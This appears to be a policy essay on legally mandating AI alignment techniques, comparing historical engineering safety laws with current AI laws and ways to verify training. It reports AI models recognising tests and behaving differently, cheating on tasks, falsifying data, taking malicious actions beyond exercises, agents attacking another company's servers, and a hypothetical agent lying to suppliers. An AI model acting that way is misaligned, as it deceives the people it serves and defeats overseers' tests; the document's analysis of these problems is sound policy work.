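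The Federal Aviation Administration's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) estimated the cost of the rule for larger airliners at $583 million over 15 years, in 1987 dollars, and the benefit at between $207 million and $724 million. The range was wide because the agency had only two recent collisions from which to predict future ones. It also could not separate the benefit of the collision avoidance system from that of another new rule, which required more aircraft to report their altitude automatically. The estimate did not affect whether the rule went ahead, because Congress had already decided that.

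Mid-air collisions per flight hour fell about tenfold between 1970 and the early 2000s, but better radar and air traffic procedures contributed. Simulation isolates the effect of TCAS. When Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory simulated encounters with and without it, TCAS cut the risk of a near-collision by a factor of about 50 if both pilots followed its instructions, but only by a factor of about four if one pilot did not respond.

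Pilots often don't respond to TCAS instructions as the designers assumed. In a study of flights around Boston in 2005 and 2006, only 13% of pilots who were told to climb did so as quickly and steeply as the designers assumed. Another 24% went the wrong way, in some cases probably because they could see the other plane and judged the instruction unnecessary. In 2002, two aircraft with the required equipment in working order collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told the Russian crew of one plane to climb, but they followed a controller's order to descend. The pilots of the other plane, a cargo jet, were obeying TCAS.

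### The slow case

Positive train control automatically brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, first recommended it after two commuter trains collided in 1969. According to the magazine Trains, the board later investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which 305 people died. Congress required it in October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

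The original deadline was the end of 2015. METRO Magazine's *PTC implementation took a leap between 2016-2018* (2019) reported that railroads had the system running on 10,163 of nearly 58,000 route miles by the end of 2016. By then Congress had moved the deadline to 2018, with a further extension to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on every required mile.

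Much of the delay came from the technology, which is more complex than an automatic coupler. Positive train control needs track maps, radios and computers that work together, including when one company's trains run on another's tracks. The case for the law was also less clear than the list of preventable accidents suggests. Collisions on main lines fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, and according to *Trains*, they had dropped dramatically even before railroads began using the system. The Transportation Research Board's *Impact of Positive Train Control*, a call for research issued after the system was in use, describes a "great need" to examine how much the requirement has improved safety.

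### The six mandates compared

The studies described above give no total cost for the cases marked with a dash.

| Case | Technique known | Required | In general use | Cost | Measured effect | How clear is the law's share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1836 | 1838 and 1852 | 1850s | – | None from the 1838 law; about 60% fewer explosions than projected after 1852 | Partly clear; better pumps spread at about the same time |
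| Boilers on land | 1884 | 1908 in Massachusetts | State by state after 1915 | – | Explosions became rare | Unclear |
| Couplers and brakes | About 1887 | 1893 | 1900 | – | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen fell from 1.7 to 0.7 | Unclear; railroads began before the law |
| Florida homes | By 1980 | 2001 | New homes from 2002 | $1 for every $6 saved | Losses 53% lower, or up to 72% | Fairly clear |
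| Collision avoidance | Early 1980s | 1987 | 1993 | $583 million (forecast) | Simulated risk cut by a factor of 50 if pilots obey | Clear for the equipment in simulation, not for the law |
| Positive train control | Recommended in 1969 | 2008 | 2020 | – | Still needs study | Unclear; collisions were already falling |

The dates in the second column are approximate, because a technique becomes known gradually. Even so, lawmakers usually waited more than a decade after engineers had a workable remedy, and most acted only after a disaster. The railroads were a partial exception, because coupling accidents killed workers one or two at a time. Aldrich attributes part of the pressure for a law to the accident statistics that the Interstate Commerce Commission first published in 1889 and 1890.

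After Congress acted, couplers and collision avoidance took six or seven years to be generally adopted, and positive train control took twelve. An alignment technique could spread faster, because a few frontier developers would have to change how they train new models, whereas railroads had to refit hundreds of thousands of freight cars. But even a six-year delay would span many generations of AI models at the current pace.

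### What the successes had in common, and what alignment has

Four circumstances helped most of these laws to pass and to work. The cases are few and all ended in legislation, so they can't prove that any of the four circumstances is necessary, but they do show which advantages an alignment mandate might lack.

In 1880, 159 boilers exploded in the United States, and each explosion left wreckage that reporters could describe and engineers could study. AI alignment has had few such visible accidents. Models misbehave fairly often in tests, but the developer is usually the first to know and largely decides what to publish. The catastrophe that a mandate would be meant to prevent has not happened yet, and waiting for it before passing a law could be fatal.

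Aviation has a partial substitute. Fatal collisions between airliners were too rare to be a useful measure of progress, so researchers counted near-collisions, defined as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. An AI regulator could similarly define an unauthorized action and require developers to report every one.

Engineers also had a theory, if sometimes an incomplete one, of why things failed. Steamboat crews knew that low water led to explosions before they knew why. By 1852 engineers understood the causes well enough to use a simple test. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure has a margin of safety, because the same forces act on the metal during the test and on the river. Alignment researchers can measure how a training method changes a model's behavior in a set of scenarios, but a model, unlike a boiler, can recognize a test,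 and they have no accepted theory of how large a margin a good score provides in new situations.

A technique that met the five conditions set out earlier would have a measured and lasting effect, which may be enough for a law even without a full theory. It would then be much more important to keep checking the results after release. TCAS passed its tests, but researchers had to watch real flights to discover how often pilots ignored it.

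Inspectors could see most of what the successful laws required. They could find the stamp on a boiler plate, watch two cars couple, or check the metal straps in a roof before the builder covered them. The 1838 law failed largely because it gave inspectors nothing definite to look for. An alignment mandate would have the same weakness if it required "training on a specification" without saying how to tell whether the training had been done properly. A model's weights carry no mark of the method that produced them, so an inspector would have to rely on training records and tests of behavior. Until outsiders have a reliable way to check those records, inspectors can't verify alignment training as they could verify what the successful laws required.

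Finally, parts of each industry often had their own reasons to want uniform rules. Railroads needed couplers that fitted other companies' cars, and boilermakers wanted to sell one design in every state. This is only partly true of AI developers. Their models don't have to fit together, so a developer loses little if its rival uses a different alignment technique or none. But developers might still want one national rule instead of many conflicting state ones, and those caught in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would gain from a rule that also bound their rivals. The western steamboat owners who supported licensing may also have wanted to bind their rivals.

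## Should the law name the technique, the result or the management process?

The engineering laws left industry different amounts of choice. The 1852 steamboat law named the valves that a boat had to carry, while the Safety Appliance Act described what a coupler had to do and let the railroads choose the design. A legislature that wanted to stop AI models from deceiving people could write the duty in any of these ways:

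- Technique-based: the developer must train every frontier model with method M.
- Performance-based: every frontier model must deceive people in fewer than 1 in 100 runs of an official test.
- Management-based: the developer must write, publish and follow a plan for preventing deception.

### How a developer could comply and still be unsafe

Suppose a developer's AI agent negotiates purchases for other companies. The developer trains it with method M exactly as the technique-based rule requires, then gives it more reinforcement learning, scored by how much money it saves. The agent finds that suppliers lower their prices when it invents a rival offer, so the training rewards lying even though the developer has obeyed the law. Legislators could ban later training that undoes the effect of M, but an inspector would then have to measure that effect, which the technique-based rule was supposed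 to make unnecessary.

Under the performance-based rule, the developer trains the agent on scenarios like those in the official test until it passes. The agent stops inventing offers but still hides its own mistakes from clients, which the test doesn't cover. Even if the agent gets through n independent runs without deceiving anyone, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the true rate of deception is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100" therefore takes about 300 clean runs. At just under that rate, an agent that carries out a million tasks a day could deceive people almost 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the agent's real work.

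Under the management-based rule, the developer's plan requires employees to read a sample of the agent's negotiations every week. They follow the plan, but they can't tell an invented offer from a real one.

### When each kind of rule suits

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish the three kinds of rule by the stage of a company's work they govern. Management-based rules govern planning, technique-based rules govern actions, and performance-based rules govern the effects on society, such as pollution or injuries. Coglianese and Lazer assume that companies usually know better than the government how to reduce a harm, but lack the motive to do it or to share what they know. The best kind of rule then depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result, and on whether the companies are similar enough, and their technology stable enough, for one method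 to suit them all.

| | Companies alike and technology stable | Companies differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Technique-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| **Result costly to measure** | Technique-based | Management-based |

Economists usually prefer performance-based rules where the government can measure the result, because each company can then choose the cheapest method that works and profit from finding a cheaper one. A company that must use a particular method has little reason to look for a better one.

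Food safety shows why a government might choose the management-based rule instead. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal most dangerous microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told processors to identify every point at which they could control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any failure. Inspectors can review the plans and records and take their own samples. Massachusetts adopted a weaker version for toxic chemicals, which requires companies to write a plan to use less of them but does not require them to follow it.

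Alignment today belongs in the bottom right of the table because nobody can reliably measure how often a model will deceive people in real use, and frontier developers, though similar at any given moment, change their training methods quickly. Under the framework, a management-based rule therefore fits best, and most AI safety laws now in force take that form. But the argument for such rules depends on companies knowing how to control the hazard. A meat processor knows that enough heat kills salmonella, so its plan can specify a temperature. A developer writing a plan against deception has no equivalent treatment to specify and can only record its best guess.

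A technique that met the five conditions set out earlier would work on every developer's models and keep working as the models improved, so alignment would move to the left-hand column and a technique-based rule would be practical. Whether a performance-based rule would be better depends on the test.

### Models that recognize tests

Models can often tell when they are being tested, so a test is a poor basis for a law if they behave well only when they notice one. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Based on the scores, a model given one record of each kind would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than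 older ones from the same company. Because the researchers asked directly, the results don't show how often models think about tests unprompted, or whether they act on what they notice.

Some models do seem to act on signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the findings very tentative.

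Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them handled safety problems worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A performance-based rule could therefore block a model that behaves well with customers, in addition to passing one that doesn't.

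Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran into this difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while its predecessor had done so in 36 of 100. Astra would have met a limit of 1 in 100. But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning setting.

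A good score on one test may also be a poor guide to how a model will behave on a similar one. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later tested Astra on hard problems that created a similar temptation to cheat, and it never cheated. The AI news site Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, as worrying that such results reflect "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives." Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated,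 so these rates may not hold on real systems either.

### Does this favor naming the technique?

If regulators can't trust the tests, naming a technique leaves them with the same problem, because researchers find out whether a technique works by testing the models trained with it. If no test can distinguish an honest model from one that recognizes tests, nobody can know that method M prevents deception, so a law requiring M would have no better basis than a law setting a limit. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) calls a proposal technically feasible when engineers agree on the methods needed to carry it out. By that standard, legislators can't yet write either rule well.

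In the hypothetical case, the best rule depends on how someone solved this problem. If they invented a cheap test that works on any model, a performance-based rule would be best, for the reasons economists give. If they needed a long research program, such as training models to deceive and checking whether M removes the deception, or studying years of real use, a technique-based rule would be better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to act during a test as it did with real users.

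An inspector could not repeat all this work for every new model, but might not need to. A dairy inspector checks the temperature of the milk in a pasteurizer without repeating the experiments that showed heat kills bacteria. Developers also have less reason to train their models to beat a research test than to beat an official test that can stop a release. Test recognition therefore favors a technique-based rule only if researchers can use methods too slow or expensive for routine inspections to establish that a technique works.

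### The belts that drivers could unhook

The history of American car safety shows how a product can pass an official test and fail on the road. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to build cars that protected people in the front seats without any action on their part, starting with some 1982 models. To pass the test, a car had to crash into a barrier at 30 miles per hour while keeping the forces on the dummies within set limits. Manufacturers could use airbags or automatic belts, which closed around people as they got in and shut the door.

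The department had expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and drivers would be able to unhook most of these belts easily and leave them unhooked. The crash test used dummies with their belts fastened, so these cars could pass and still leave many real drivers unprotected.

In October 1981 the department's road safety agency withdrew the requirement before it took effect. The agency no longer expected the rule to increase belt use enough to justify its cost, which it put at about $1 billion. State Farm and other insurers sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the withdrawal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, which it had found effective. Five also thought it had dismissed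 automatic belts too quickly. An automatic belt stays in use unless someone detaches it, so some people who wouldn't bother to fasten an ordinary belt might leave an automatic one attached.

The court sent the decision back to the agency without ordering it to require airbags. A new rule in 1984 again allowed either device. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new passenger cars by the 1998 model year.

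An American agency that had adopted a performance-based alignment rule would face a similar duty. If developers found an easy way to pass the test without making their models safe, the agency would have to consider requiring a stronger technique it knew about, or explain why not, before dropping the rule. The decision does not bind Congress, which can repeal a safety law without giving reasons. The decision would also help less today than it did in 1983, because the agency in that case already knew of an effective alternative.

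### Limits based on the best technique

Pollution law often combines a technique with a result. Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency studies the plants in an industry and identifies the best treatment technology that the industry can afford. It then bases the legal limit on how much pollution remains after that treatment. Plants may use any method that meets the limit.

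For alignment, a regulator would find the technique that produces the least deception in tests and set the limit at the rate it achieves. Developers could not claim that the limit was impossible to meet, and they could still look for cheaper methods. But a limit based on what is achievable may not be safe. Anthropic's best training data left a misalignment rate of about 1% in its tests, and nobody has shown that 1% would be acceptable in real use. With so few frontier developers, the limit might also depend on one company's results. That company would have a reason to hide its best results if it wanted an easy limit, or to advertise them if it wanted one that its rivals couldn't meet.

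The regulator would still need a measurement it could trust. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI regulator could similarly check test results against records of the AI's real work. But deception is harder to measure than exhaust because a successful lie may go unnoticed.

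The US Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency require particular equipment or working methods, instead of setting an emissions limit, when measuring emissions isn't practical. For example, the agency requires demolition crews to wet asbestos before removing it, because nobody can measure all the dust that escapes from a building site. The act lets a company use another method if the company proves that it reduces pollution at least as much.

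A good law about a proven alignment technique could require developers to use it or show that their alternative works at least as well. The burden of proof would fall on the developer that wanted an exception, so the regulator would not need to judge every model by a test score. Tests could still catch obvious failures, and a management plan could cover problems that the technique was not designed to prevent.

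### Regulating the company instead of the model

All three versions of the rule depend on knowing which models they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large AI companies rather than to individual models. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

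They mainly criticize defining a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Developers also adjust and combine existing models, so it can be hard to say when they have made a new one. And some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than any of them is alone.

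The proposal concerns whom the law covers, so it is compatible with any of the three kinds of rule. A technique-based law could require a covered company to use method M on every model it runs, including those only its own staff use. The company could not escape this duty by keeping a model just under a computing threshold. It might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Such splitting would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

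A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating only the largest companies would then be inadequate, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would continue to pose their own risks. They say they have no very good answer for the other companies.

A proven technique would make this problem easier, because a small company can follow written steps without the risk committees and specialist staff that a management-based rule might require. A law could therefore impose the full set of duties on the largest developers and only require the use of method M from smaller developers that train sufficiently capable models. The law would again need a threshold based on the models themselves to determine which smaller developers it covered.

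## Do the AI laws now in force require any alignment technique?

No AI law in force in late 2026 requires a named alignment technique. The European and American laws are management-based, meaning that developers write and follow their own plans for controlling risk. China's rules regulate training more directly. They set numerical limits on harmful training data and a minimum rate at which a model must refuse forbidden requests, but they leave the training method to the developer.

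| Instrument | Who must comply | Start date | Maximum penalty | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Management-based |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | July 2025 | None of its own | Management-based |
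| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Management-based |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Management-based |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | As in California | 1 January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Management-based, with an outside audit |
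| China's generative-AI measures and security standard | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | August 2023; national standard from November 2025 | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Performance-based tests, with technique-based checks on training data |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | None | Management-based and voluntary |

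### The European Union

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries this risk, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers based outside the EU must comply if they offer such a model there.

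The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The act therefore requires one safety technique by name, but it is a way to find faults, not to remove them through training.

An annex to the act requires developers to document how they trained a model and, where applicable, how they adapted it, "including alignment and fine-tuning". A developer that had done no alignment training would have none to describe, and that alone would not break the documentation rule. But the lack of alignment training might break the broader duty to reduce systemic risks, which, according to the act's preamble, can arise from problems of control related to "alignment with human intent".

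These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market.

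In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must consider, among other things, whether a model tends to deceive people or is misaligned with human intent. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they intend each model to behave, which amounts to disclosing a model specification. This includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse.

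The code does not require developers to train their models on the specification. It gives examples of safety measures, such as filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse some requests, and asks developers to choose measures that are appropriate to the risk and hold up against deliberate attack. If a technique met the five conditions set out earlier, a developer that skipped it would struggle to argue that something weaker was appropriate. The Commission might then be able to require the technique in practice without a new law, but it would have to win that argument with each developer.

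### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

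The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. None of the ten is alignment training. The statute mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only to make clear that they count toward the 10^26 operations.

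California's legislators did recognize misalignment as a hazard. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and one type is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The blackmail rates described earlier came from such tests, so developers would not have to report them. OpenAI would not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under this definition either, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way or the attack had caused injuries or catastrophic damage.

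A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a developer can make an alignment technique legally binding on itself. If its framework promised to train every frontier model with method M, skipping M would be illegal in California, even though no legislator had chosen the method. But the developer could drop the promise by changing the framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have abandoned its old commitment to pause in the same way if that commitment had been part of such a framework. The fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework.

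The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a performance-based rule, although it specified no numerical threshold or test. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

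The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects and to report incidents within 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the act. The office probably could not use this power to impose a training method, since the act only requires companies to describe and follow their own methods.

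Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register with the state from January 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report, with any necessary redactions.

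The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to check whether the developer's safety methods work. If a developer committed in its framework only to "reasonable steps to reduce deceptive behavior", almost any training would meet that commitment, and an honest auditor would have to report that the developer had complied.

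Congress could still override all three state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan 2026 draft that would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains it as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that acting early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better laws.

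A company allowed to write its own rules can write ones it already meets. SB 53 is open to this objection because, according to its preamble, the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily before the law required them. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, consumer and AI safety groups argued that the government should set binding standards itself.

SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law dropped that requirement. It still bans materially false statements about risk, protects employees who report dangers or violations, and requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally,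 normally every three months. These measures could expose a company that lies about its plan, but they would not do much about a company that honestly follows a weak one.

Government standards would answer the objection only if the government knew what to require. It does not yet know this for alignment, so the case for leaving the method to companies holds until a technique meets the five conditions. Singer and colleagues also treat SB 53 as provisional, calling it "a critical first step," and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

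### The White House accord

The federal government requires less by law than the states do, but it has addressed alignment more directly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking or gaining access to other systems in unintended ways.

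Under the accord, auditors assess whether a system works as its designers intended, which is very nearly the definition of alignment. No American state law assigns auditors that task so explicitly. But the accord does not specify what counts as passing or how auditors should determine it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

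The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

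The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". Monitoring can reveal a misaligned model but does not align it. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. A company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment but no penalty, so the accord is not a mandate in the sense used here. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

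### China's tests for content

China regulates model output much more closely. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company only develops or uses internally. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the problem through measures such as further training the model. None of the European or American laws described above names training as a remedy.

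Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for these assessments, and a national standard based on them took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble passing the assessment. The 2024 version set out these steps:

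1. Before using a source of training data, the company samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the company must not use the source.
2. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
3. During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of their quality.
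4. The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, from a bank that covers 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
5. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of permitted ones, which include questions about Chinese politics, history and culture.

The last step is somewhat sophisticated, because a model that refused everything would pass a test of refusals alone. The third step comes closest of anything in these rules to requiring an alignment technique. A company using reinforcement learning could follow it by having the reward model give safer answers higher scores. But the standard does not specify how much safety should count or which training method to use. A company might also reach some of the pass marks with a filter that blocks forbidden words, without changing the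 model's weights.

Together, the steps amount to mandatory content control. They push developers to make models respect certain limits, which is part of alignment, but the government sets those limits, and they mostly concern what a model says. An AI agent could answer every test question acceptably and then lie to a supplier or break into a server, because none of the questions tests for such behavior. The pass marks would also be far too low for that kind of misconduct. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable in a chatbot with a filter but would be alarming in an agent with access to bank accounts.

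The Chinese rules are still evidence that a government could administer a mandate. Hundreds of services have registered under them, so a government can set numerical requirements for training data and model behavior without stopping companies from releasing products.

China may soon regulate more than content. In November 2026 the government announced plans to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover how developers train a model as well as what it outputs after release. If a proven alignment technique existed, China could require it under a system that already checks training data and tests models, whereas the American states would first have to decide that companies should no longer choose their own technique.

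## Can an outsider check that a developer applied the technique correctly?

Suppose the law requires method M, and a developer reports that it has trained its new purchasing agent with M. An outsider who wants to check this has three claims to examine:

- The developer ran M as the law describes it, on suitable data and for the full length.
- The model that customers use is the one that this training produced.
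- M had its intended effect on this particular model.

A legal mandate can fail in three independent ways. A developer in a hurry might leave out half of the training examples. It might train one model properly for the inspectors and sell a different one. Or it might do everything the law requires and still produce an agent that lies to suppliers, because of something in the agent's data or earlier training.

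A rule that requires a specific technique appeals to a regulator that can't trust test scores, but it helps little if the regulator has to take the developer's word for how it trained the model.

### How much access each check needs

The table lists the main ways of checking, roughly in order of how much access the developer has to give. Cryptographic proof is an exception: it comes last because it requires the most changes to how the developer trains its models, although in principle it reveals the least.

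| Means of checking | What the outsider needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Written records and time with staff | Whether the developer's account is complete and consistent | Invented records |
| Resident inspectors | Months on site and internal data | Whether daily practice matches the account | Details of the training itself |
| Weights and logs | The model, its training data and its logs | Signs of hidden behavior, gaps in the record | A carefully forged log |
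| Re-running parts of training | The code, saved copies of the weights and suitable computers | Whether the recorded steps produce the recorded weights | Small changes outside the sample |
| Cryptographic proof | A training system built to produce proofs | The same as re-running, without disclosure | Whatever the proof system does not yet cover |

An outsider can find weak arguments by reading a developer's documents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought was poor evidence about overall risk because of the survey's sample size and framing. But a reviewer who sees only documents can't tell whether a training log is real.

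On-site inspectors can compare the documents with what people actually do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Inspectors at an AI developer could ask engineers why they restarted a training run or what a line in a log means. They could not usefully watch the training itself, because it consists of an enormous number of calculations on thousands of chips.

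An inspector who has the weights, logs and data can also look for hidden behavior and missing records. Someone has to repeat at least part of the training to learn whether the records are accurate.

### Replaying a run from its record

Repeating an entire frontier run would cost about as much as the run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023) describes a cheaper approach, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince a verifier that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights:

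1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in its data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the slightest change to the file produces a completely different code.
2. The developer combines the hashes into a single number, called the seed. A public formula turns the seed into the model's random starting weights and the order in which training will use the data.
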